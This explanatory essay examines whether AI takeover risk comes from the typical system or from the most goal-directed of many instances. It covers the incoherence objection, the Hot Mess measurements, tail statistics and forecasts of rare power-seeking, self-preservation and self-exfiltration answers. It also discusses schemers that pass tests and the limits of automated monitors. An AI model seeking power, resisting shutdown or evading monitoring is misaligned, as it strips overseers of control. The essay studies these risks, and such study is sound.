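# Does AI risk depend on the typical AI system or on the most goal-directed one among many?

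## What is the incoherence objection, and what does the reply claim?

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems irreversibly gain control of the institutions and resources that people depend on, against people's wishes. In the standard argument that this could happen, developers build systems that are more capable than any human and that pursue goals, some of which differ from what people want. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system with a wrong goal has reason to acquire them, and people are an obstacle to its doing so.

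The incoherence objection is to the step about goals. AI systems contradict themselves, lose track of long tasks partway through and give different answers to the same question. Taking power would presumably require a long effort toward one goal, against resistance, and a system that drifts between goals seems unlikely to manage it.

One reply to the incoherence objection is that it describes the typical AI system, which is the wrong one to look at. Companies run a huge number of AI systems in many versions, and perhaps the most persistent one is persistent enough to be dangerous, even if the rest don't pursue goals consistently. Or perhaps companies select systems for persistence, in which case incoherent systems will soon stop being typical. People often conflate these two arguments, but they need different evidence because the first depends on chance and the second on selection.

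### Terms

The argument depends on which meaning of "AI system" is used. A **model** is one set of weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the program responds to its input. An **instance** is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task, and a popular model runs as a great many instances at once. A **configured agent** is a model together with its instructions, memory, tools and permissions. The same model behaves differently in a plain chat window than it does with access to a company's email and an instruction to keep going until the customer pays. **Fine-tuning** trains an existing model further, which changes its weights and so, strictly speaking, produces a new model.

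**Goal-directedness** is the degree to which a system keeps pursuing one outcome through obstacles and changing circumstances. A coding agent that gets a program working despite a permission error and a full disk is more goal-directed than one that stops at the first error. **Power-seeking** is acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task requires. An agent that asks for the one password it needs is not power-seeking in this sense, but one that creates a spare administrator account for itself is. A system can be highly goal-directed without seeking power. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a review of the literature on agency and power-seeking, stresses that both are matters of degree. Each can therefore have a **tail**, the rare, extreme end of its distribution.

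**Incoherence** is behaviour that serves no consistent objective or undoes its own effects. It is different from *error incoherence*, a statistical quantity discussed below.

### Pseudo-agents

The conceptual form of the objection comes from Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which lists gaps in the takeover argument. Grace argues that "goal-directed" covers very different machines and that the takeover argument works for only some of them. It works for a utility maximiser, a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed valuation of outcomes, given its beliefs. Such a system has a reason to control anything that gives it influence over the outcome, which for many valuations means almost everything. But a machine can tend to bring about an outcome in many circumstances and still pass up most chances to make that outcome more likely. Grace calls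 machines that push toward particular goals without being utility maximisers *pseudo-agents*.

True maximising is computationally intractable, so every real goal-directed system, including a human being, is a pseudo-agent. The important difference between systems is how closely they approximate a maximiser. Grace illustrates the range with a thermostat, then one with a better algorithm, then one that works the windows, and finally a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by buying research, influencing the culture and building a mining empire. Near the thermostat end are what she calls weak pseudo-agents, which make an outcome much more likely but act less like maximisers than people do. A builder could assemble one from a huge stock of if-then reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but it would not search for strange new ways to do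 so. It would also have no pressure to become more coherent, because none of its reflexes leads to that.

Grace also doubts that incoherent systems reliably repair themselves. She imagines an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and corrects this by valuing them the same as pears. This moves the tie, but the entity's preferences are still circular. She thinks failed repairs are probably rarer than successful ones, but says she does not know.

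Grace's case is strongest for routine work. A set of reflexes can tidy a house because somebody knew beforehand which reflexes tidy houses. Nobody knows which reflexes would achieve something that has never been done, such as curing a stubborn disease, and a system that reliably achieved it would have to find routes its designers had not foreseen. Her case also depends on her separate view that economic incentives do not clearly favour the most goal-directed end of the spectrum. In her sketch of a world where the objection holds, she allows for a few systems at least as agentic as humans. The reply concerns these systems, which make up a small part of that world's economy.

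### The hot mess theory

The empirical form of the objection began with a survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a research scientist at Google Brain. He was testing what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence, that agents tend to behave less coherently as they become more intelligent. He asked four acquaintances to list machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, which gave him 60 entities. Five raters then sorted the list by intelligence and six others sorted it by coherence. None of the raters knew the hypothesis. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

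Sohl-Dickstein called the result suggestive and listed its weaknesses. There were few raters, and they had similar backgrounds. They agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have understood the question differently. That is plausible because the question covered both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A person with many interests scores badly on the first but may do well on the second. Clever behaviour may also look incoherent because the observer doesn't understand it.

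In his most important caveat for the question of takeover, he suggests that the capability a system applies to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it uses coherently. With invented numbers, a system of capability 10 that uses 80 per cent of it coherently applies 8. A system of capability 100 that uses only 30 per cent coherently applies 30, so it is the more formidable opponent despite being less coherent.

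Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the opinions with measurements. The work came out of a fellows programme at the AI developer Anthropic, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the authors. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of the single runs around that average. The formulas are:

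error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

Error incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance between repeated runs rather than from systematic bias. It ranges from 0, when the errors are all the same, to 1, when they have no common direction.

For example, suppose three systems each attempt a coding task ten times, and two automatic tests check the code from each attempt. A failed test scores 1 and a passed test scores 0.

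| System | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fails each test in 5 runs of 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B: always passes the first test, always fails the second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| C: fails each test in 1 run of 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

A and B fail equally often, but B fails in the same way every time, as a system with a fixed wrong goal would. C is by far the most reliable of the three, yet it has the highest error incoherence. This is possible because error incoherence describes the makeup of a model's errors, not how many it makes.

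The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions in science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), 500 real software problems from SWE-bench, where unit tests check whether the repair works, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept disconnection. The team ran each question at least 30 times. They also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a mathematical function.

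The most robust finding is that error incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions on all the tasks. Because harder questions tend to involve longer reasoning, the team also compared runs on the *same* question, split at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error incoherence, though accuracy hardly differed between the halves. However, using a setting to request more reasoning slightly lowered error incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

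The effect of scale was inconsistent. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models tended to make less coherent errors, but the trend was noisy, and Llama3, one of the other model families tested on MMLU, did not show it. In the optimiser experiment, larger transformers reduced bias faster than variance, meaning that they learned where the minimum was sooner than they learned to move toward it consistently.

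Averaging several of o4-mini's answers on GPQA reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as theory predicts, without changing bias. The team considers this impractical for an agent acting in the world, which usually cannot undo an action and try again. Still, the result means that error incoherence depends partly on the checks around a model, so a configured agent can be more consistent than the model alone.

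In a blog post accompanying the paper, Hägele and colleagues infer from this that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. They do not offer the same reassurance about goals that developers train for by mistake, and they think safety researchers should focus relatively more on those.

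### What the measure captures

Critics objected to both the quantity and the inference. On the quantity, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, gives the example of a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. The model's error incoherence is enormous because its variance is far larger than its bias, but the post argues that this is no reassurance that the model won't coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. The post adds that a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as extremely coherent.

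The critic's numbers support the critic's point more strongly than the post shows. A model might do its job in 999 of 1,000 runs and single-mindedly try to seize the server in the other. If the attempted seizure scores 1 and the job scores 0, the error is 0.001, the squared bias is 0.000001 and the variance is 0.000999. These match the critic's figures almost exactly if "bias" there means squared bias. Error incoherence is then 99.9 per cent, even though the bad run was coherent from beginning to end. The formula compares runs with each other and doesn't measure whether any single run is coherent, so a rare failure of any kind will show up as variance.

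The incoherence objection can be partly defended. If a model misbehaves differently from one instance to the next, the instances have no common aim, and a lone power-seeking copy cannot rely on the other instances to help it. This affects how much harm the copy could do, but the lack of coordination does not make the copy itself any less coherent.

The same forum post objects that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, systems that behave well in order to misbehave later. The objection is only partly right, because a schemer that consistently acted on its hidden aim during the measurements would register as bias. But a schemer that answered every test question correctly would register no error. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a system with misaligned internal objectives may look compliant because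 compliance is useful to it. The same paper describes the current evidence for deliberate scheming as limited and often anecdotal. The method could therefore miss a schemer, but that alone is no reason to think any system is scheming.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias exists only relative to a target, so their measure needs a well-defined one, such as a correct option, a unit test or a function to minimise. When they removed the answer options from the safety questions, they could still measure how much the answers varied, but not their bias. They accept that this limits what anyone can conclude about open-ended goals and hidden objectives, which are the basis of the worry about takeover. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses the term "incoherence", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence" in the same places. The second term is better, though "consistency of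 errors across runs" would be better still.

The finding about length can't be explained simply by harder tasks producing more random mistakes. In the squared-error version of the formula, a test that a model fails more often contributes a *smaller* share of variance, as a comparison of A with C in the table shows, so a higher error rate alone would have the opposite effect. It is harder to rule out an explanation based on how the questions are built. On many questions, a short line of reasoning can plausibly reach only one or two of the options, while a long one can reach all of them. Answers from long runs would then vary more whatever model produced them, and comparing runs on the same question does not remove this effect.

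The findings about scale provide weaker support. The forum critic calls the headline claim that larger models are often more incoherent "basically false", and the current blog post describes the relationship as inconsistent, which is the fairer summary. The optimiser experiment is clean, but a tiny transformer that misses the minimum because it lacks skill is very different from a capable system with the wrong aim. Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that, among all possible dynamical systems, those that act as optimisers of a fixed objective are vanishingly rare. But systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, and training has produced some, so rarity alone doesn't show that training won't produce optimisers.

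Other critics would drop coherence as the test. Jakub, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, proposes asking how much influence a system exerts on its environment. According to a comment on a forum copy of Sohl-Dickstein's essay, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the essay is reassuring only if a more powerful agent must also be the more coherent planner to harm a weaker one. That premise is hard to believe, because the survey ranks cleverer animals as less coherent, and they still prey on less clever ones.

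### The reply in two versions

The reply can grant a good deal of the objection. It can grant that the typical instance is a weak pseudo-agent, and that when it fails it fails erratically. The **chance version** is the form of the reply in which unplanned variation among many instances produces a dangerous one:

1. People run a very large number of instances.
2. The instances differ in goal-directedness and power-seeking for reasons nobody planned, and some of the differences last through an instance's whole task.
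3. The spread is wide enough, given the number of instances, that at least one probably passes the level at which it would try to take power and keep trying.
4. That one instance, or a few acting separately, could succeed before people or other AI systems stopped it.

The **selection version** is the form in which developers, buyers or competition favour more goal-directed systems:

1. Developers can make systems more goal-directed on purpose, through training or through the way they configure agents.
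2. Buyers and competition reward them for doing so.
3. The reward continues up to a degree of goal-directedness at which power-seeking follows, even if nobody wants the power-seeking.
4. Systems of this kind, singly or together, could take power before people or other AI systems stopped them.

An average over runs does not refute the chance version. Suppose a million instances all score 20 on a goal-directedness scale from 0 to 100. If ten of them scored 95 instead, the average would rise only to 20.00075, a difference no practical experiment could detect. Thirty runs per question would also be unlikely to include an exceptional instance. If one run in a thousand behaves in some alarming way, a sample of 30 has about a 3 per cent chance of containing at least one such run.

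The average does not support the chance version either, because it is equally compatible with the ten existing and not existing. The experiment's inability to detect them is not evidence that they exist. Someone who believes in the ten needs a reason to think that the distribution extends that far. A large number of instances is not enough, because a million copies of a system that cannot score above 30 will include none that scores 95. How far the extreme of a large group lies from its middle depends on the shape and source of the variation.

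In the Hot Mess experiments, runs differed mostly through **within-run variation**, which is new randomness at each step of one instance's work. There was little **between-run variation**, which means differences that stay fixed throughout one instance's work, such as its instructions, memory or fine-tuning. On the multiple-choice tests, the team varied the worked examples placed before the question, using ten sets with three runs each. A model's weights and tools stayed the same across its runs. Real deployments vary far more than that, and the second premise of the chance version requires a lasting difference. An instance that persisted only through new luck at each step would need that luck to hold for the entire campaign. Hägele and colleagues remark that variance usually accumulates along a trajectory unless something corrects it. If within-run variation is all there is, their remark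 counts against the chance version.

The selection version does not need several of these premises. It needs no accident, and it needs neither a vast number of instances nor a long tail, since one successful product line could supply the dangerous systems. Nor does it need a single system to be enough, because systems the market favours will exist in large numbers. It does need continued pressure in one direction, unlike the chance version, in which a dangerous instance could turn up by accident even in a market that strongly preferred docile tools. Both versions need the last premise, that the dangerous systems could win, but the chance version needs a stronger form of it, in which one instance or a handful could win against everybody else.

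Evidence about typical systems also bears differently on the two versions. If selection works as its proponents say, goal-directed systems become typical, at least among products that companies buy for their autonomy, so averages matter a great deal. Repeated measurements showing that the most autonomous agents on sale remain incoherent over long tasks, in the ordinary sense as well as the statistical one, would count directly against the selection version. So would evidence that companies settled for Grace's weak pseudo-agents because they did the work and caused less trouble.

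## How far can the extreme of many systems lie from the typical one?

A large number of instances makes a dangerous one likely only if each instance has some chance of being dangerous. Call that chance p, and suppose that N instances vary independently. One instance is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, which gives:

chance of at least one dangerous instance = 1 − (1 − p)^N

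Nobody has measured p, so the numbers here and in later examples are illustrative. If p is one in a million and N is a million, the chance of at least one dangerous instance is 63 per cent. It isn't 100 per cent because one dangerous instance per million is only an average, and some groups of a million will contain two or three while others contain none. Three million instances raise the chance to 95 per cent. But if p is one in a billion, a million instances have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a dangerous one.

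When p is small, the result depends almost entirely on N multiplied by p, so a thousandfold error in p is as bad as a thousandfold error in N. p is also much harder to estimate, because it depends on where the danger begins and on how many instances lie beyond that point.

### The shape of the tail

Order statistics are the ranked values of a sample, and the relevant one here is the largest. If F(x) is the probability that one draw is at most x, then F(x)^N is the probability that N independent draws are all at most x. This gives the distribution of the maximum and therefore its average, the expected maximum.

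The table shows how far the expected maximum lies above the mean for three distributions, measured in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread).

| Number of draws | Uniform | Normal | Pareto, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 155 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 1,560 |

In a uniform distribution, all values between a floor and a ceiling are equally likely. The largest of a thousand draws is already very close to the ceiling, and more draws cannot pass it. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has no ceiling, but its tail thins so fast that the maximum of N draws grows only roughly as the square root of the logarithm of N. The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, in which the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Its maximum grows as N^(1/α). With α at 3, a thousand times as many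 draws give a maximum about ten times as high.

These examples represent the three cases of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its main theorem is that if the maximum of N independent draws, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as N grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The theorem does not determine which family applies to goal-directedness.

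The risk depends heavily on which distribution goal-directedness follows, even when the mean and standard deviation are the same. Suppose instances become dangerous at six standard deviations above the mean. If goal-directedness is uniformly distributed, no instance reaches that level. If it is normally distributed, a million instances have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one that does. If it follows the Pareto distribution in the table, about 3,300 of the million do.

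Testing could rule out some of these shapes. A thousand draws from that Pareto distribution would include about three beyond six standard deviations, which a careful tester would notice. A mixture is harder to detect, because its extreme cases have a different cause from the ordinary variation. For example, men's heights fit a normal distribution well, with a mean of roughly 171 cm and a standard deviation of roughly 7 cm, which would make the tallest of four billion men about 2.15 metres tall. But Sultan Kösen of Turkey is 2.51 metres tall, because a pituitary tumour kept him growing. If some odd combination of instructions and memory had a similar effect on one AI instance in 100,000, a million instances would include about ten such cases, but a test of a thousand would have only a 1 per cent chance of including any.

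Nobody has measured how far the most goal-directed AI systems lie from the typical one, and extremes are uncertain even for task success, which is much easier to measure. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, times skilled people on software tasks and records how often AI agents complete the same tasks. Two standard curves describe about equally well how success falls as tasks get longer. But they differ by a factor of 20 on the length of task that an agent completes 99 per cent of the time, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. He slightly prefers the shorter estimate, but says the data don't support one over the other. If METR's data leave that much uncertainty about failures that happen once in a hundred attempts, they can hardly show how goal-directed the most extreme system in a million would be, especially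 since goal-directedness is harder to score than task success.

Companies can measure some tails in actual use. Anthropic tracks how long Claude works in a single turn of Claude Code, its coding agent. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that other factors contributed, such as experienced users' growing trust. If so, part of this tail comes from how people use the model. But long turns are weak evidence of goal-directedness, since a big, easy job also takes time, and an argument about a million instances concerns cases a thousand times rarer than the turns above this percentile.

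Goal-directedness also has no agreed scale, and the shape of a distribution's tail depends on the scale. If scores follow a Pareto distribution, their logarithms have a much thinner tail, although the change of scale doesn't affect which instances are dangerous. Calling the tail heavy is therefore informative only if the scale has a practical meaning, such as the number of steps for which an instance keeps pursuing one outcome.

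### Luck at each step and lasting differences

Suppose a plan takes 200 steps, and an instance has a 0.9 probability of staying on its goal at each step, regardless of earlier steps. Its probability of completing the plan is 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even among a million such instances, the chance that any completes the plan is less than one in a thousand. At 0.99 per step, one instance has a 13 per cent chance, and about 134,000 in a million would complete the plan. Raising the per-step probability from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore increases the chance of at least one completion far more than running a million instances instead of one.

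Running more instances helps so little in the first case because an instance has to be lucky at every step. With a 10 per cent risk per step, one instance in a thousand lasts about 66 steps, one in a million lasts 131, and one in a billion lasts 197. Each thousandfold increase in N adds about 66 steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that real agents fail in roughly this way. He found that METR's results on 170 tasks fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need for the task. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person one day would then have a 25 per cent chance of completing one that takes two days. Ord presented this as suggestive and had not formally tested the fit. The results also measure only whether agents succeeded, and an instance can fail for lack of skill while still pursuing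 its goal.

Lasting differences between instances change the calculation. Suppose that one instance in 100,000 has a 0.99 probability of succeeding at every step, perhaps because of its instructions, and the rest have 0.9. A million instances include about ten of the more reliable ones, and the chance that at least one of those ten completes the plan is about three in four. Suppose instead that every instance draws a new success probability at each step, with the same one-in-100,000 chance of getting 0.99. Each instance's chance of completing the plan falls back to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The two cases would look the same in a snapshot of all the instances at any single step, but only the first supports the chance version.

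Lasting differences between instances can create a heavy tail where none existed. Ord noted in a footnote that averaging over tasks with different constant risks gives a success curve with a thicker tail than any single task has. The same mathematics applies to instances with different fixed risks of losing their goal. If those risks follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative, the average is a shifted Pareto curve. With the same average risk as before and α at 3, about 1,900 of a million instances complete the 200 steps, and one in a million lasts more than 2,800 steps.

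This result depends on a few instances that have almost no risk of losing their goal. The gamma distribution always includes such instances, but a real population may not. If every instance had at least a 5 per cent risk per step, a million would complete the plan about 35 times at most, however the risks varied above that floor. A lasting advantage also has to be large enough for the length of the plan. An instance with a 1 per cent risk per step has a 13 per cent chance of completing 200 steps, but only about two chances in a billion of completing 2,000.

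The earlier example assumed that a single lapse ruins the plan. If notes or a supervising program return a distracted instance to its goal nine times out of ten, a 10 per cent risk of a lapse at each step becomes a 1 per cent risk of an unrecovered one, and an unremarkable instance does as well as the steadier ones in that example. How much harm a lapse does depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which analyses 10,664 agent runs, reports that the success rate fell by a roughly constant proportion for each added stretch of work. That proportion varied with both the model and the task. Among three families of tasks, every model's success rate fell most steeply in the one where a single misapplied edit invalidates all later steps. A campaign for power would probably involve both recoverable and unrecoverable lapses, since an instance could repeat a failed purchase but might not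 recover from alerting its operators.

Luck is hard to tell from lasting differences in existing data. Ord changed his mind in 2026 after a new analysis of METR's results, and concluded that an agent's risk of failure falls as a task goes on. If so, this would help the chance version, because an instance that had survived the early steps would be more likely to survive the later ones. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curves cannot establish this, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls during every task.

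Repeated runs of the same task can show whether an agent fails at random or always fails on particular tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at tasks of a certain length. Two runs of the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time if every task is a coin toss for the agent, but half the time if it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. Zhao used repeated runs to test whether the risk of failure stays constant during a task. If it does, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a comparable two-hour task once. If the risk falls, the two-hour task is easier.

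When Zhao applied the test to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results counted against a constant or falling risk. In the newer release, the results depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Nobody can verify the test's assumptions from these data. Zhao notes that the results could also mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

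The chance version needs lasting differences between instances, but Zhao's are between tasks, so the results don't show whether unusually persistent instances exist. They do mean that METR's data give no good reason to expect an ordinary instance to become steadier the longer it works.

### Instances that share their weights

The formulas for the maximum assume that instances vary independently, but instances of one model have the same weights. To allow for this, suppose that each instance's goal-directedness is the sum of a shared part and an individual part:

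score = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × E

M is drawn at random once for the whole model, and E is drawn separately for each instance. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square roots keep the standard deviation of the score at 1 and make ρ the correlation between any two instances' scores. The scores are independent at ρ = 0 and identical at ρ = 1.

M raises or lowers all the instances equally, so the highest instance is simply the one with the highest E. Since M is zero on average, it drops out of the expected maximum:

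expected maximum = √(1 − ρ) × expected maximum of N independent draws

For a million normally distributed instances with pairwise correlation ρ, the expected maximum is 4.9 standard deviations above the mean at ρ = 0, 3.4 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9. Highly correlated instances rarely differ much from one another, so the most extreme one is much less extreme than it would be among a million independent instances.

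However, correlation does not lower the average number of dangerous instances. Suppose the danger begins at a threshold of four standard deviations. Without correlation, a million instances would include about 32 past the threshold on average, and almost certainly at least one. At ρ = 0.9 the average is still 32, but in about 199 cases out of 200 no instance is past the threshold. In the remaining case, the whole model is unusually goal-directed, and the number of instances past the threshold varies widely. It is no more than about 15 in half of these cases, but over a thousand in about one in seven, and these rare outcomes account for most of the average. The danger from a whole model being unusually goal-directed is different from the danger from a single instance that is exceptional by chance.

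Running more copies of a model doesn't reduce the uncertainty about M or add new draws of it. New draws come from training new models. With 30 independently trained models, the expected maximum of M is about 2.0. If each runs as a million instances and ρ is 0.9, the most goal-directed instance is about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for a million instances of one model. Even this assumes different companies' models are unrelated, which is doubtful.

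At high correlations, it is most useful to ask what the whole model is like, and testers are better placed to answer that. Testing a few hundred instances would measure a normally distributed M fairly precisely, provided the tests bring out the relevant behaviour. The individual part is still a problem if it has a heavy tail. At ρ = 0.9, the factor √(1 − ρ) would reduce the Pareto maximum in the table from 155 to 49, which is still large.

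The formula also assumes that the correlation between instances is the same in every situation. Instances may behave almost identically in ordinary use but quite differently after an unusual instruction. Testers who measured the correlation on ordinary work would then underestimate the extremes. Or an unusual situation may push every instance in the same direction, which would make the correlation highest where it does the most harm.

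### Which number to count

Public counts of running agents cover small parts of the industry. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, September 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. They made more than a billion decisions that month. An automated monitor screened each action first and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human. A blocked or flagged action need not involve power-seeking, so these figures are not an estimate of p.

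Outside the laboratories, most people run few agents. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* analyses 30 days of Claude Code data and reports that 84 per cent of users never had more than two sessions active at once, while 4.7 per cent reached four or more. The count covers one product and leaves out sub-agents started by those sessions, so it is probably too low for the heaviest users. The total number of agents could still be very large, because many people may each run one or two.

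The right N depends on what varies and on what the harm requires. If a single decision can cause the harm, such as deleting a database, the right N is a billion decisions, though decisions within one instance are not independent. That N is wrong for a long campaign, which requires one instance to make many suitable decisions in a row.

For a campaign, it makes more sense to count every instance that runs during the period of concern. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents lasted an hour before another replaced it, the platform would run 720,000 in a day. But the total should include only instances with enough time, access and computing power to carry out a long plan, which excludes a copy that answers one question and stops.

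Even this total is too high if many instances are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that repeated attempts by one AI at one METR task all had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases. If the attempts were independent given the length of the task, this would have happened in about 60 per cent. Their statistical model therefore gives less weight to additional runs, because much of their information is redundant. Part of the agreement comes from the tasks, since some are unusually easy or hard for their length, so 83 per cent is not an estimate of ρ. Still, rerunning the same agent on the same task provides less variety than the same number of independent runs would.

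For the chance version, the best N is probably the number of *differently* configured agents that have the time and permissions for a long plan. If all the lasting variation comes from the configuration, a million instances spread over a thousand configurations amount to a thousand draws. For a normal distribution, the expected maximum is then 3.2 standard deviations above the mean instead of 4.9. Neither Anthropic's count nor Jellyfish Research's distinguishes configurations, and either could be far from the right N.

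How much the number of systems matters again depends on the tail of the distribution. Under a normal distribution, increasing N from one million to ten million raises the expected maximum by less than half a standard deviation. Raising the average by the same amount, as fine-tuning might, would raise the maximum just as much. Under the Pareto distribution with α = 3, the same tenfold increase in N more than doubles the expected maximum.

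## Can rare behaviour be forecast before it appears at scale?

A developer who tests a thousand configurations of a model will probably miss a danger that affects one in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from such a test by measuring how close each query comes to failing.

### How the forecast works

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can lead to a refusal in most runs and a harmful answer in a few. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a query produces a given behaviour its *elicitation probability*, p. (Here p describes a single query, whereas earlier it stood for the share of dangerous instances.) Queries with a p of 0.01 and 0.000001 would probably both look safe in a single run, but the first is 10,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour.

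The method has four steps:

1. Measure p for each test query.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a rarer share, and convert the score found there back into a probability.

The conversion makes extrapolation easier because the score has no upper or lower limit, while probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.99 become scores of about −1.9, 0.4 and 4.6.

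If ψ is the score that one query in n reaches, the line is:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

With 1,000 test queries, the highest score represents the top one in 1,000 and the tenth-highest represents the top one in 100. Using a straight line assumes that the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three families in extreme value theory. Jones and colleagues give only an informal reason to expect this, so the case for the method depends on whether its forecasts are accurate.

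Suppose the fit gives a = −2 and b = −6. Then the score is ψ = (log n − 6)/2, and the probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

| Top query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.70 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 10,000 | 1.61 | 0.82 |
| 100,000 | 2.76 | 0.94 |

The paper's solved formula has a minus sign before b where the algebra gives a plus. This looks like a misprint, since the minus sign would put the top query in 100 at 0.995.

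A developer who tested 100 of these queries would typically see no p much above 0.13, but would forecast that the worst query in 100,000 would fail 94 per cent of the time. The line also shows how common a given level of risk is. In this example, about one query in 840 has a p above 0.5.

### 100,000 system prompts

One of the experiments comes close to testing the chance version's claim about differences between configured agents. It varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. Differences in system prompts are variation between runs, which the chance version depends on.

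Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), a 2024 model, wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 domains, such as sales and medicine, and in 15 tones. It also wrote 107 questions, of which 41 concerned power-seeking, 33 self-preservation (avoiding being taken offline) and 33 self-exfiltration (moving its weights or important information elsewhere). Each question had two options, one of them misaligned. In one question, a government agency wants help with its decisions, and the model can either analyse data for existing policies or create new policies, which counts as power-seeking.

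The same model then answered the questions under the different system prompts. The text it received stopped just before the answer letter, so the researchers could read off the probability of the misaligned letter without repeated runs. They used 100 to 1,000 system prompts to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and extrapolates from their mean and standard deviation.

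| Average error in forecasting | Straight line | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p on one question | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| The same, when no tested prompt had exceeded 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Highest combined p on ten questions | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Share of prompts with p above 0.5, in powers of ten | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The forecast and the baseline differ most in the last row, where the forecast share was typically wrong by a factor of about 11 (1.05 powers of ten) and the baseline by a factor of more than 12,000. A factor of 11 is still large, but averaging the forecasts from many test sets reduced it to between three and four.

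On single questions, the baseline underestimated the worst prompt in about nine out of ten forecasts, so the extreme prompts were more extreme than a bell curve fitted to all the prompts would suggest. This modestly supports the chance version. But the straight line usually overestimated the worst prompt, and underestimated it in only about a quarter of forecasts, so the true tail seems to lie between the two. In a separate experiment, Jones and colleagues noticed that their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further.

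Developers most need forecasts for the cases in the second row, where no tested prompt has yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The errors are larger there, and the advantage over the baseline is smaller. The average error in the first row is probably low partly because some questions already had a tested prompt with a p close to 1, which left little to predict.

The third row is the most relevant to goal-directedness. For random sets of ten questions about the same type of behaviour, the researchers calculated each system prompt's mean, geometric mean and minimum p. A prompt with a high minimum makes the misaligned choice likely on all ten questions, which is the closest the experiment comes to a general disposition. Averaged over the three measures, the straight line's absolute error was slightly higher than the baseline's and its logarithmic error was slightly lower, so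 it had no clear advantage. The method therefore succeeds mainly at forecasting that some prompt will make the misaligned choice likely on a particular question.

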